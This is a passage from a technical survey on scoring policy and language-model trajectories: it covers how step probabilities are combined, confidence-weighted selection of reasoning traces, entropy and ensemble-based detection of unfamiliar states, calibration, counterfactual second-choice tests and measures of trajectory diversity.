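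Deleting only consecutive repetitions also gives very different products to failures that are otherwise alike. An agent that moves back and forth between two cells never occupies the same cell twice in a row, so none of its steps are deleted. If each step has a probability of 0.55, a hundred steps of this movement have a product of about 10⁻²⁶, while a hundred steps of standing still are reduced to one step with a product of 0.55. The average is 0.55 in both cases.

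### How language-model researchers dealt with length

Most of the evidence on combining step probabilities comes from language models. A language model is also a policy, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the product of a response's token probabilities is exactly the probability that the model writes that response to a given prompt.

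*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) traces the length problem to early work on sequence generation, which noted that the joint probability of an output depends on its length. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that, without a correction, short answers automatically look less uncertain than long ones. Malinin and Gales popularised the usual correction, length normalisation, in 2020. It replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is 1 divided by this mean.

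Normalising matters most when sequences are long. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compared raw and normalised probabilities within one uncertainty score. The differences were small and inconsistent on short answers to questions about images, but on long answers the normalised version outperformed every other method compared. The drawback is theoretical, since part of the score's mathematics assumes the model's actual probability of producing an answer, and the normalised value is not that probability.

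Dividing by length can also leave a bias in the other direction, towards longer answers. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, sampled 64 answers to each question in a mathematics benchmark from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Longer answers tended to have higher average log-probabilities. On a second benchmark, perplexity gave high confidence to responses that contained no answer, often because the model had begun repeating itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it adds many probable steps and raises the average. The average rises for the same reason when the agent in a grid assigns high probability to pushing against a wall for 95 steps.

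The paper's own score, self-certainty, is also an average over tokens, but it measures how far the model's whole distribution at each step is from uniform. It had little relation to response length and was lower for the responses without answers. The bias therefore depended on the quantity being averaged as well as on the averaging.

### Average confidence against the weakest stretch

Researchers disagree about whether an average hides the steps that matter. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that it does, because many confident tokens can hide a breakdown in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Kang and colleagues had already addressed this kind of objection. They note that models that grade reasoning step by step often use the lowest grade, but argue that an early mistake can lower the reasoning model's confidence in everything that follows, which lowers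 the average too. They illustrate this with a quadratic equation solved with an error in the first step, and leave open whether another way of combining the tokens would work better.

Fu and colleagues compared rules for scoring chains of reasoning, called traces, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They tested 23 pairings of five open models with five sets of hard questions, four from mathematics competitions and one from graduate-level science. For each problem they generated 4,096 traces and repeatedly drew 512 of them. They scored every trace, kept the most confident 10%, and chose the answer by a vote weighted by confidence.

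The score for a single token is the average of −log p over the k most probable candidates. This is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With three candidates at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 it is 2.03, and with three equal candidates it is 1.10. Across the 23 pairings, the accuracies were:

| Part of the trace that set its score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
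| None (plain majority vote of all 512) | 83.0% |
| First 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| Whole trace, averaged | 83.9% |
| Worst window of 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Worst window of about 1,000 tokens | 84.0% |
| Worst window of about 2,000 tokens | 84.4% |
| Last 10% of tokens | 84.6% |

The widest window beat the whole-trace average by half a point overall, which is weak support for the claim that averaging hides what matters. The window did better in 11 pairings of model and competition, the average did better in 10, and two were tied. The largest gap came from GPT-OSS-120B on one competition, where the average scored 80.3% and the window 92.0%. Without that pairing, the overall difference disappears. The plain vote scored 92.9% in the same case, so the average had concentrated the vote on confident wrong answers.

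Narrower windows did worse, which counts against scoring a trace by its single weakest token. Position seems to matter at least as much as weakness, since scoring only the end of the trace gave the best result and scoring only the beginning was worse than using no scores. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) also found little difference between scoring the weak steps and scoring the whole trace. Its rankings, based on each trace's least probable tokens, had a correlation of 0.983 with rankings based on the average log-probability of the full trace.

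Regardless of its accuracy, a worst-window score makes it possible to stop a run early. The score never rises as the run continues, so the run can stop once it drops below a threshold. Fu and colleagues used this to abandon weak traces. Combined with a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed, it reduced the number of generated tokens by 44% to 85%. The product and the minimum also never rise, but an average can.

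### Confidence over an agent's run

A language model that works as an agent calls software tools and reacts to the results, so its runs resemble trajectories in reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether action probabilities could separate successful runs from failed ones, using five models and four sets of tasks, three of them in simulated customer service. Each turn produces an action made of many tokens, so they first reduced each turn to one number, such as the product or geometric mean of its token probabilities. They then combined the turns by taking the average, the minimum, or the first or last value.

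The scores were evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A score with no information gets 0.5. The rule for combining the scores from a run's turns could turn a useful score into a misleading one. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the turns gave 0.73, taking the minimum gave 0.50, and using only the first turn gave 0.23. No rule was reliable across tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the minimum gave 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks.

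Of the 240 results for scores based on token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. Many of these could be noise, because the airline set had only 50 tasks and some models almost always succeeded or almost always failed. But 21 had 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5, whereas chance alone would produce about six. On the customer-service tasks, the best single rule averaged 0.53.

Bouchard and Chauhan did not multiply across turns. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, did, using confidence levels that GPT-5.1 stated in words at each step instead of token probabilities. The product looked excellent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Matsnev then replaced every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, and in a further check scored each run simply as 1 divided by its number of steps. These are the ranges of AUROC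 over three ways of prompting the model:

| Score | ALFWorld | WebShop (online shopping) | REAL (copies of real websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

On ALFWorld, the confidences added no information beyond the length of the run, and on WebShop they added only a little. Matsnev's formula includes the root that would make the score a geometric mean, but geometric means of random numbers contain almost no information about length, so the results fit a plain product. These results show the flat-grid problem in a real experiment. Failed runs are long and long runs have small products, so the product appears to predict failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) raises the related concern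 that pooled confidence scores mix real foresight with the depth of the run and the difficulty of the task.

The main argument for using the minimum instead is that one failed step often ruins the whole run, however confident the agent was in the other steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adopts this weakest-link principle, but it holds only if the agent cannot recover. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents often retry a failed call or change their plan, and then the failed step does not decide the outcome. In the REACT experiments, the minimum therefore makes more sense for the gridworld with holes, where a wrong move next to a hole can end the run, than for the flat one, where a wrong move loses two points, one for the move and one for the way back.

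### How far this carries over to control tasks

The effect of length on a product is arithmetic, so it applies to any policy, but the accuracy comparisons are less general. On one of the mathematics competitions, Fu and colleagues' traces averaged about 29,000 tokens, so a 2,000-token window covered around 7% of a trace. In a 16-step run through the flat grid, 7% is about one step, so a windowed score is the same as the minimum.

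The closest work in control concerns vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Many represent a movement as several tokens, such as one for each joint, so a single action has several probabilities to combine. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) use the largest and the average token uncertainty within an action as baselines for detecting failures, with the average giving a smoother estimate. If every action has the same number of tokens, summing the surprisals within each action ranks the actions the same way as averaging them.

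Some scores also cover several time steps, mostly to raise an alarm while the robot is moving. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines the entropy of the robot's planned movements over a sliding window, and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) includes a running average of action probabilities among its baselines. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) calculates uncertainty at each step but does not score whole trajectories. There seems to be no direct comparison of the product, the average and the minimum over complete runs of one fixed control policy.

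A comparison on the flat grid would take little compute, but comparing complete runs would be unfair. Failed runs always last 100 steps, while successful greedy runs last at most 80. A policy with the same action probability in every cell would therefore have a lower product in every failed run than in any successful one, even though its certainty never changed. Scoring the same number of steps from each run, such as the first five, would remove the advantage of shorter runs.

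## Whether a low action probability is a sign of weakness

Several methods for examining a trained policy treat low action probabilities as a warning. Altmann and colleagues (2024) wanted trajectories with low certainty because these contain more varied decisions and may end in failure. Sequeira and Gervasio regard uncertain states as those where an agent should ask a person for help or needs more training. In their example, an agent in a combat game faces a larger force than any it met in training and spreads its probability more evenly over its actions. Zolfagharian and colleagues rely on the narrower claim that a small disturbance changes the agent's action more easily when the top two actions are close.

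Experiments with REACT and STARLA only indirectly support the idea that a low action probability is a sign of weakness. REACT rewards a run for having a different certainty from the other runs, whether higher or lower. If nine runs have an average action probability of 0.5 and the tenth has 0.95, the certainty term favours the tenth. STARLA minimises certainty together with reward and a predicted fault probability, so its success against random testing does not show the effect of certainty alone.

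### Ties between good moves

Suppose the target in the flat grid is eight cells to the right of the agent and eight cells below it. Until the agent reaches the target's row or column, moving right and moving down are equally good, so a perfect policy could give each a probability of 0.5. It could then give the one remaining good move a probability of 1.

An agent that goes all the way right and then all the way down makes eight moves with probability 0.5 and eight with probability 1, for an average of 0.75. An agent that alternates between right and down makes 15 moves with probability 0.5 and one with probability 1, for an average of 0.53. A search for low certainty would pick out the second run, even though both runs are as short as possible, return 34 and come from the same flawless policy.

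When two moves earn the same reward, chance events in training can leave one of them with a probability of 0.95 instead of an even split. The policy then appears certain about a choice that does not affect the reward.

An action can also have a low probability because the policy divides its probability among many similar actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can open a drawer by pulling at different points on the handle. If ten neighbouring grip positions each have a probability of 0.09, the chosen action has a probability of only 0.09, even though the policy puts 90% of its probability on gripping the handle.

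### How training sets the probabilities

Some training algorithms spread the probabilities deliberately. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the objective includes a bonus for randomness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FLAG*, write the amount the agent collects at each step as

r(s,a) − α log π(a|s)

The second term is the action's surprisal multiplied by α, a positive number called the temperature. Since average surprisal is entropy, a higher α gives the policy a larger reward for spreading probability more evenly across actions.

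The optimal probabilities in a single state follow from this objective. Let Q(s,a) be the value of action a, meaning the total the agent can expect after taking it, including later bonuses. The policy should maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

A small increase in π(a|s) changes this total at a rate of Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) − α. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise moving a little probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate would raise the total. So Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) is a constant, and rearranging gives

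π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α)

where b runs over all the actions. Suppose "right" has a value of 10 and the three other moves have a value of 8. With a temperature of 0.5, "right" gets a probability of 0.95. With a temperature of 2 it gets 0.48. The values and the best move are the same in both cases, so the difference in certainty comes entirely from a setting that the developer chose.

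For any two actions, the formula also gives

Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂) = α log(π(a₁|s)/π(a₂|s))

If the top two actions have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 and the temperature is 1, the second action is worth only 0.22 points less than the first. For a policy that has reached this optimum, a narrow margin means that the choice matters little, so it is more reassuring than worrying. But a real network only approximates the optimum, and its probabilities reflect value estimates learned from limited experience. In a state that the agent rarely visited, the true difference in value could be much larger than the probabilities imply, and the less probable action could even be the better one.

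Kim and colleagues illustrate harmless indifference with a task in which a point moves to one of four symmetrically placed targets. From the centre, all four are equally good, so the optimal policy divides its probability among four directions. Many continuous-control policies use a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only one peak. Such a policy must either concentrate its probability on one target or spread it widely enough to include the useless directions in between. Its certainty therefore depends partly on the distribution shapes the developer allowed.

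This affects REACT's robot-arm experiments, because Altmann and colleagues trained those policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. Many SAC implementations adjust α during training to keep the average entropy near a preset target. In those implementations, the chosen target largely determines the average certainty in the training states, so that average is little evidence of how well the policy has learned the task.

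### Confident errors

A policy can be highly certain and still make serious mistakes. In Suau's corridor, heading for the door at position 6 is right only with the key. The policy ignores whether the agent has the key, so its action probabilities there are the same either way, and so is every certainty score based on them.

A policy network can even become more certain as a state moves further from the training data. Take a policy with two actions that calculates the logarithm of their odds as 0.5 × (x − 5), where x is the agent's position. If training covers positions 0 to 10, the preferred action has a probability of at most 0.92 there. At position 30, where the agent has never been, the probability rises to 0.999996, because the formula doesn't account for the lack of experience.

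To find out how often this happens in practice, one can measure whether a policy's entropy is higher in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

### Policy entropy as a detector of unfamiliar states

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tested a detector called PEOC, which uses the policy's entropy in a state to score whether that state is out-of-distribution, meaning outside the range the agent met in training. They reasoned that good behaviour is mostly non-random, so training should lower the entropy in the states the agent visits and leave it higher elsewhere.

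They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained 40 policies with PPO, each on four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum return of 10. They then collected states from the training levels and from newly generated levels, about 10,000 of each for the test. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen state from a new level gets a higher score than one from a training level.

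| Detector | Median AUROC over eight policies |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first training update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Policy entropy of the finished policy | 0.63 |

The three comparison methods use the game images but not the policy. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images, then flags any image it reconstructs badly. SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL generate artificial outliers and train a classifier to distinguish them from real data.

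The finished policy had the lowest median, and its results ranged from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.76. Entropy fell during training, as Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted, but the best detector was the network after the first of 150 updates, when it had learned almost nothing about the game. Under their theory, detection should improve with training, because the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar states should grow. They suggest that the network's early layers first pick up general features of the images, which happen to separate old levels from new ones, and later concentrate on features that help the agent score.

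The relevant number for judging a trained policy is 0.63, but it measures only how well entropy detects new levels. A policy may still play a new level well. Sedlmeier and colleagues note that it would be extremely valuable to distinguish unfamiliar states that a policy can handle from those it can't.

In Bouchard and Chauhan's 2026 tests on language-model agents, no scoring rule reliably detected failure itself across tasks either.

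### Disagreement between value estimates

A more direct way to detect a lack of experience is to train several estimators and see where they disagree. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a method called UBOOD. The method targets epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and shrinks with more, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data cannot remove.

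UBOOD works with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The network has ten output layers, called heads, that share the earlier layers but start from different random weights. In some versions, each head also learns from a random sample of about 70% of the data. The uncertainty score is the variance of the ten heads' estimates. Training brings these estimates closer together in situations where the policy had plenty of experience, while their initial differences remain in others.

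An example with three heads shows why this separates indifference from ignorance. In a familiar cell with two equally short routes, their estimates for right and down might be 30 and 30, 31 and 30, and 30 and 31. The moves are nearly tied but the heads agree, so the uncertainty is low. In a cell the agent has never visited, the estimates might be 40 and 10, 5 and 35, and 21 and 21. The first head's estimates alone would suggest high confidence in going right, and only comparing them with the others shows that they are unreliable.

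Sedlmeier and colleagues tested UBOOD on a gridworld of 12 by 4 cells, divided into two rooms. In training, the agent always started in the left part of the grid and had to reach a goal in the right part. For the test configurations, they moved the range of start positions to the right and the range of goal positions to the left, one column at a time. They moved the landing pad in a similar way in a second task, a version of the game LunarLander.

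The method flagged a state as unfamiliar if the state's uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the average for the training data. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged states that came from a changed configuration with the share of states from changed configurations that the method flagged. In the gridworld, the multi-head versions scored from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a shift of five columns. In LunarLander, the best score was 0.903.

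The lowest score is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every state would score 0.667 if both kinds of state were equally common. But some errors were unavoidable. After a shift of one column, four of the five start columns and four of the five goal columns are still within the training ranges, so 64% of runs begin with a combination that could have occurred in training. Detection was best after a shift of five columns, where there is no overlap with the training ranges.

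The multi-head uncertainty also rose as the agent's return fell, as a measure of weakness should. Not every estimate of epistemic uncertainty did this. A version based on dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the output changes, scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the gridworld. Its reported uncertainty fell sharply between two configurations even though the return also fell.

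Both tasks were small. UBOOD also requires the extra heads during training, so a developer can't apply it to a finished policy that has only one head. Training ten more policies would only partly solve this, because their disagreement would show where the training method gives unstable results, and those may not be the places where this policy is weak.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the decisions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Checking this requires a definition of "correct". Wu and colleagues studied imitation policies, which learn to copy an expert's demonstrations, so they counted an action as correct if it matched the expert's.

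They examined three existing models that control robot arms from written instructions. PerAct and RVT were poorly calibrated on individual tasks, while CLIPort was fairly well calibrated. To correct the probabilities, they used temperature scaling, which chooses the softmax temperature that best fits a small set of expert demonstrations (25 per task for PerAct and RVT and 100 for CLIPort). The scaling leaves the most probable action unchanged.

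Wu and colleagues then had the robot choose the action whose neighbourhood had the highest total probability, rather than the single most probable action. This avoids isolated peaks, where the model assigns a high probability to one position but low probabilities to the surrounding ones.

| Model | Most probable action | Best neighbourhood | Best neighbourhood, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct (success rate) | 0.382 | 0.385 | 0.414 |
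| RVT (success rate) | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.623 |
| CLIPort (average reward) | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The gains are modest, and for RVT the effect of calibration is hardly larger than the statistical error. The result was stronger in unfamiliar scenes. When Wu and colleagues added small distracting objects to a block-stacking task, CLIPort's average reward fell from 0.95 to 0.80 if it took the most probable action, but only from 0.98 to 0.97 with the neighbourhood rule. Even in scenes unlike those in training, the full distribution contained useful information that the top probability did not.

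The results for PerAct also give some support to the view that low certainty is a sign of weakness. Of its 18 tasks, pushing buttons had both the highest success rate and the lowest maximum entropy. But this compares different tasks, and a task with more acceptable gripper positions will have a higher entropy however skilled the policy is.

Even a perfectly calibrated policy splits its probability between tied actions. If an expert goes right in half of the demonstrations and down in the other half, the policy gives each move a probability of 0.5. Reinforcement learning usually has no expert to compare the policy with, so "correct" has to be defined by the action's consequences.

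### States where the choice matters

Sequeira and Gervasio describe a study by Huang and colleagues, who call a state critical if the value of one action is far above the others. A policy is usually highly certain in such states. Huang and colleagues showed people the critical states of two policies for the video game Pong, one of which had trained for much longer. They then asked them whether they trusted each policy and whether they would take over control in a series of test states. Seeing the critical states led people to an appropriate level of trust.

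HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir, selects video clips on a similar principle. It measures the importance of a state by the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values of its actions. People who watched its clips of three Pacman agents judged the agents' relative skill more accurately than people who watched clips chosen by other methods.

A policy can risk losing more in a state where it is nearly certain of its action than in one where it is evenly split. In REACT's second grid, an agent next to a hole and ten steps from the target earns 50 − 10 = 40 points by carrying on and loses about 50 by stepping into the hole, a difference of about 90. If a good policy gives the safe move a probability of 0.99, an agent that samples its actions still loses an average of about 0.9 points per visit to that cell, whereas a 50–50 choice between two equally short routes loses nothing.

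The two approaches can be combined, since a low margin indicates that the policy's action is easy to change and a large value gap indicates that changing it would greatly reduce the expected return. A policy is fragile in states where both are true. However, the optimal maximum-entropy policy never has a low margin and a large gap in the same state, unless the temperature is high. Fragile states mostly come from inaccurate learning, and the policy's own estimates may contain the same inaccuracy, so finding these states requires evidence of what happens after each action.

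### When there is no probability to score

REACT's certainty score is questionable for policies with continuous actions. Probability densities can exceed 1, so the score's formula has no upper limit for these policies.

If that formula uses raw densities, they outweigh the rest of the score. A Gaussian over three force components has a peak density of 63 when each standard deviation is 0.10 and 48 when it is 0.11. Two runs with that small difference in spread would differ by about 15 units of certainty, while their local diversity can differ by at most 1.

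Implementations of SAC usually distort the score further by passing the Gaussian's output through tanh to keep each force component between −1 and 1. Near the limits, tanh squeezes a wide range of outputs into almost the same action, which raises the density. For example, an output of 2 becomes a force of 0.96, where the density is 14 times the Gaussian's density at 2. The score would therefore rise whenever the robot pushes at nearly full force, even if the Gaussian is no narrower.

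An alternative measure, which always lies between 0 and 1, is the probability that a second draw from the policy would land within a fixed distance of the chosen action. For one component with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of landing within 0.05 of the peak is 0.38, and for a standard deviation of 0.02 it is 0.99. The distance is arbitrary, but it is explicit and can be based on the precision the task requires of the robot.

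For Q-learning agents, action probabilities depend on the method used to convert value estimates into probabilities. Zolfagharian and colleagues' definition of certainty does not specify a method, and the usual one, softmax, is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change which behaviour is best, but it turns a value gap of 1 into a gap of 10. In a two-action task, this raises the top probability from 0.73 to 0.99995.

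Sequeira and Gervasio suggest computing evenness from normalised values. The simplest normalisation divides each value by the total, but this makes almost every decision look tied when the values are large. For example, 100 and 99 become 0.503 and 0.497. It also fails with negative values. In Mountain Car, one of STARLA's two test tasks, the agent loses a point per step, so typical values might be −100 for the better action and −110 for the worse. The worse action then gets the higher normalised value, 0.524 against 0.476.

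Reporting the gap between the two highest values in points of reward would be simpler, because it requires no conversion. A deterministic policy that outputs a single force has neither probabilities nor a ranking of alternatives, so any certainty score for it has to come from another model, such as a set of separately trained value estimates.

### Forcing the second choice

With a simulator, a tester can distinguish indifference from weakness without relying on the policy's own numbers. The tester saves the simulator's state at one step of a run and lets the policy continue with its most probable action. The tester then restores the state, forces the second most probable action for one step, and returns control to the policy. The difference between the two returns is the loss from taking the second action. If the environment or the policy is random, the tester needs to average several runs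 of each kind.

Combined with the margin, the loss distinguishes cases that look the same in a certainty score:

| Margin | Second choice costs little | Second choice costs a lot | Second choice does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Indifference | Fragile decision | Hesitant error |
| Large | Firm habit with little at stake | Sound decision in a critical state | Confident error |

The tester also has to look at the returns themselves. If an agent is stuck in a corner and scores −100 whichever action it takes, the loss is zero even though the agent has failed. In a task with more than two actions, it also helps to force actions beyond the agent's top two, since its third choice may be the only good one.

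Suppose a greedy agent moves back and forth between two cells because, in each cell, the policy gives the move towards the other a probability of 0.55. The agent never reaches the target, so its return is −100. If forcing the second choice gets the agent out of the loop and it reaches the target ten steps later, the return is 40. The "loss" is then −140, which shows that the policy's first choice was a mistake.

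A large loss does not always mean that the second action was bad, because the policy may behave poorly afterwards. In the flat grid, a route that starts by going down may be as short as one that starts by going right, but a policy trained from one start may have learned only the route to the right. If it stalls after the forced move down, the return falls from 34 to −100. The grid is simple enough to calculate the shortest route from every cell, so a tester can confirm that a perfect agent would have lost nothing by going down first.

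With continuous actions there is no second choice, but the tester can force an action a fixed distance from the chosen one. For a maximum-entropy policy with a finite list of actions, the tester can also compare the measured loss with the loss implied by the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 imply that taking the second action instead of the first loses 0.22 points. The measured loss may differ somewhat because the implied loss includes entropy bonuses, but a measured loss of 90 points would mean that the probabilities badly understated the danger.

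In most tasks, the test needs one extra run for each alternative action at each step. In the flat grid, it needs no extra runs once the tester has a greedy run from each of the 80 starts, because, apart from the effect of the 100-step limit, the return after a forced move is the return from the cell it leads to, minus one point for the move.

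## Measuring how varied the behaviour is

A policy's runs can differ because they start in different places, or they can differ even from the same start. Researchers call both diversity, but a policy can have either without the other. A greedy agent in the flat grid can produce 80 different runs from its 80 starts, but only one from each. A kitchen robot that samples its actions might lift a cup first in half of its runs and a bowl first in the other half, wherever its arm starts.

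### Comparing runs from different starts

Altmann and colleagues measure variety across starts with two numbers. Local diversity is the share of the available positions that a run visits:

D_local(τ) = (number of distinct positions in τ) / (number of available positions)

A run of 16 steps that never revisits a cell covers 17 of the 81 open cells, which gives 0.21. Altmann and colleagues treat a high value as informative, because an agent that covers more ground has usually strayed from the direct route. A low value is harder to interpret, because an agent scores 2/81, or 0.02, whether it moves back and forth between two cells until the step limit or starts next to the target and reaches it in one step.

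Global diversity measures how far a run lies from the others in a set 𝒯. It uses a distance δ between two runs. For each position in one run, take the distance d to the closest position in the other run. Then do the same in the other direction, add everything up, and divide by the total number of positions:

δ(τ, τ′) = [Σ d(s, τ′) + Σ d(s′, τ)] / (|τ| + |τ′|)

where s runs over the positions in τ and s′ over those in τ′. The global diversity of τ is its distance to the nearest other run, divided by the largest possible distance between two positions:

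D_global(τ, 𝒯) = min δ(τ, τ′) / d_max

If two runs each cross three cells of the 9 by 9 grid, side by side in neighbouring rows, every cell is one unit from the closest cell of the other run, so δ = (3 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 1. The largest possible distance on the grid is between opposite corners, √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3. If the set contains only these two runs, each has a global diversity of 1/11.3, or about 0.09.

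Altmann and colleagues call δ the one-way distance, although it adds up distances in both directions. The second direction matters when one run contains the other. If a three-cell run matches the first three cells of a straight nine-cell run, all its cells are at distance 0 from the longer run. The longer run's other six cells are 1 to 6 units from the shorter run, so δ is 21/12 = 1.75.

Most runs cannot score close to 1. Two shortest routes between opposite corners of the grid that follow opposite edges have a δ of 3.8 and a score of only 0.33.

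### Why the nearest run counts

The 2024 REACT paper mentions the average distance to the rest of the population as a general estimate of diversity, but uses the distance to the nearest run so that identical runs score 0. The average can reward duplicates. Suppose four runs each cross the grid in a straight line along a row, and the distance between two runs is the difference between their row numbers. With two runs in row 1 and two in row 9, each run has an average distance of 5.33 from the other three. Moving them to rows 1, 4, 6 and 9 lowers the overall average to 4.33, even though there are now four different routes instead of two. The average distance to the nearest run rises from 0 to 2.5.

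In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) use the squared distance to the nearest neighbour to train sets of policies that differ from one another. They note that this measure is closely related to a standard entropy estimate, which sums the logarithms of the nearest-neighbour distances between samples. The logarithm penalises duplicates more severely because it falls without limit as two samples approach each other.

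The drawback of using the minimum is that two copies of the same route both score 0, even if that route is unlike every other in the set. Anyone who adds up the scores to judge a whole set should remove duplicates first.

When the policy samples its actions, global diversity also mixes the two kinds of variety. Runs from neighbouring cells may be far apart because their starts lead to different behaviour or because the agent happened to draw different actions. Running the policy several times from each start would separate these causes, since the distances between runs from the same start show how much of the variety comes from chance.

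### What positions leave out

The distance δ depends on where two agents went, not on when they were there. An agent that crosses a row from left to right and one that crosses it from right to left are at distance 0. The distance also doesn't reflect speed, because REACT deletes consecutive repetitions of a state before comparing runs.

Routes with very different outcomes can also differ only slightly in position. For example, a completed 16-step route and one that stalls a cell before the target differ by a single cell, so δ is 1/33 and the score is about 0.003.

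Parts of the state other than position have no effect either. In Suau's corridor, where an agent must carry a key to a door, two runs over the same positions count as identical even if only one agent has the key. Altmann and colleagues note that the state description could include other objects, such as obstacles or targets. If the layout changes, they suggest another metric, such as Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another.

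Levenshtein distance between move sequences would distinguish the two directions of travel, but not the two parallel three-cell runs. Both runs consist of "right, right", so their distance would be 0.

A continuous space has infinitely many positions, so the 2024 paper calculated local diversity by dividing the number of distinct positions visited by the length of the run. But a moving robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same coordinates, so nearly every run scores about 1. The 2025 paper instead divides the space into boxes and counts the boxes that the run visits.

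Boxes make the measure meaningful, but its scale depends on their size. With boxes 0.05 wide, a cube with sides of 0.5 contains 1,000 of them. A 50-step run can visit at most 51, so local diversity cannot exceed about 0.05. With boxes twice as wide, the cube contains only 125, and the maximum rises to 0.41. REACT does not weight local diversity against certainty, so box size also determines how much local diversity counts.

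### Behaviour descriptors

A researcher can reduce each run to a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises the run, instead of comparing runs position by position. For two-legged robots, the descriptor is often the fraction of time each foot touches the ground. A walking robot might have the descriptor (0.6, 0.6), and one that hops on its left leg might have (0.5, 0). The researcher can then divide the possible values into boxes and count the kinds of behaviour in a set of runs by counting the occupied boxes. Quality-diversity searches keep the best example found in each box.

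The designer can choose numbers that capture what position leaves out. For a button-pressing task, Braun and colleagues used the robot arm's pose and the contact forces between the button and different parts of the arm. Pressing the button with a different part of the arm therefore counts as different behaviour.

A descriptor can only distinguish behaviour along the dimensions its designer chose. For example, foot contact does not separate an upright walk from a crouched one if the feet touch the ground equally often. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) set out to learn descriptors automatically instead.

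AutoQD describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps slightly less weight. It converts each state-action pair into 100 numbers of the form cos(w · x + b), up to a constant factor, where x describes the state and action. The values of w and b are drawn at random once for each cosine and then kept fixed. The average of each cosine over a run depends on how often each state-action pair occurs. Two different policies might have the same average for one cosine, but they are unlikely to match on all 100.

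Averaging over five runs gives each policy a summary of 100 numbers. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two policies' summaries approaches an established measure of the distance between the policies' distributions of states and actions as the numbers of runs and waves grow. Because the summaries reflect actions as well as states, they can distinguish an agent moving right through a row from one moving left through the same cells.

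A hundred numbers are too many to divide into boxes, since even ten intervals per number would give 10¹⁰⁰ boxes. AutoQD therefore uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the summaries vary most, and keeps four of them as the descriptor. It recalculates these directions several times as the search finds new policies, giving more weight to policies with higher returns. This weighting is questionable when the aim is to examine failures. Removing it made no significant difference in a test on a simulated walker, so someone studying a fixed policy could probably leave it out.

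Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared learned and hand-made descriptors in the same search on six simulated robot tasks. They measured the results with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different behaviours in a set. The score is 1 if all members are identical and equals the size of the set if they have nothing in common. The learned descriptors scored higher in five tasks. For a two-legged walker, for example, they scored 12.2 and the hand-made ones scored 1.6.

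The Vendi score was calculated from the same kind of summary that AutoQD uses, which favours AutoQD. But AutoQD also beat the hand-made descriptors in all six tasks on a combined score for quality and diversity that was calculated with the hand-made descriptors. Its weak cases show that a learned descriptor can capture the wrong differences. In Walker2d, AutoQD concentrated on movements of the lower joints and missed gaits that lift the whole leg, and in HalfCheetah it found many ways of sliding slowly along the ground.

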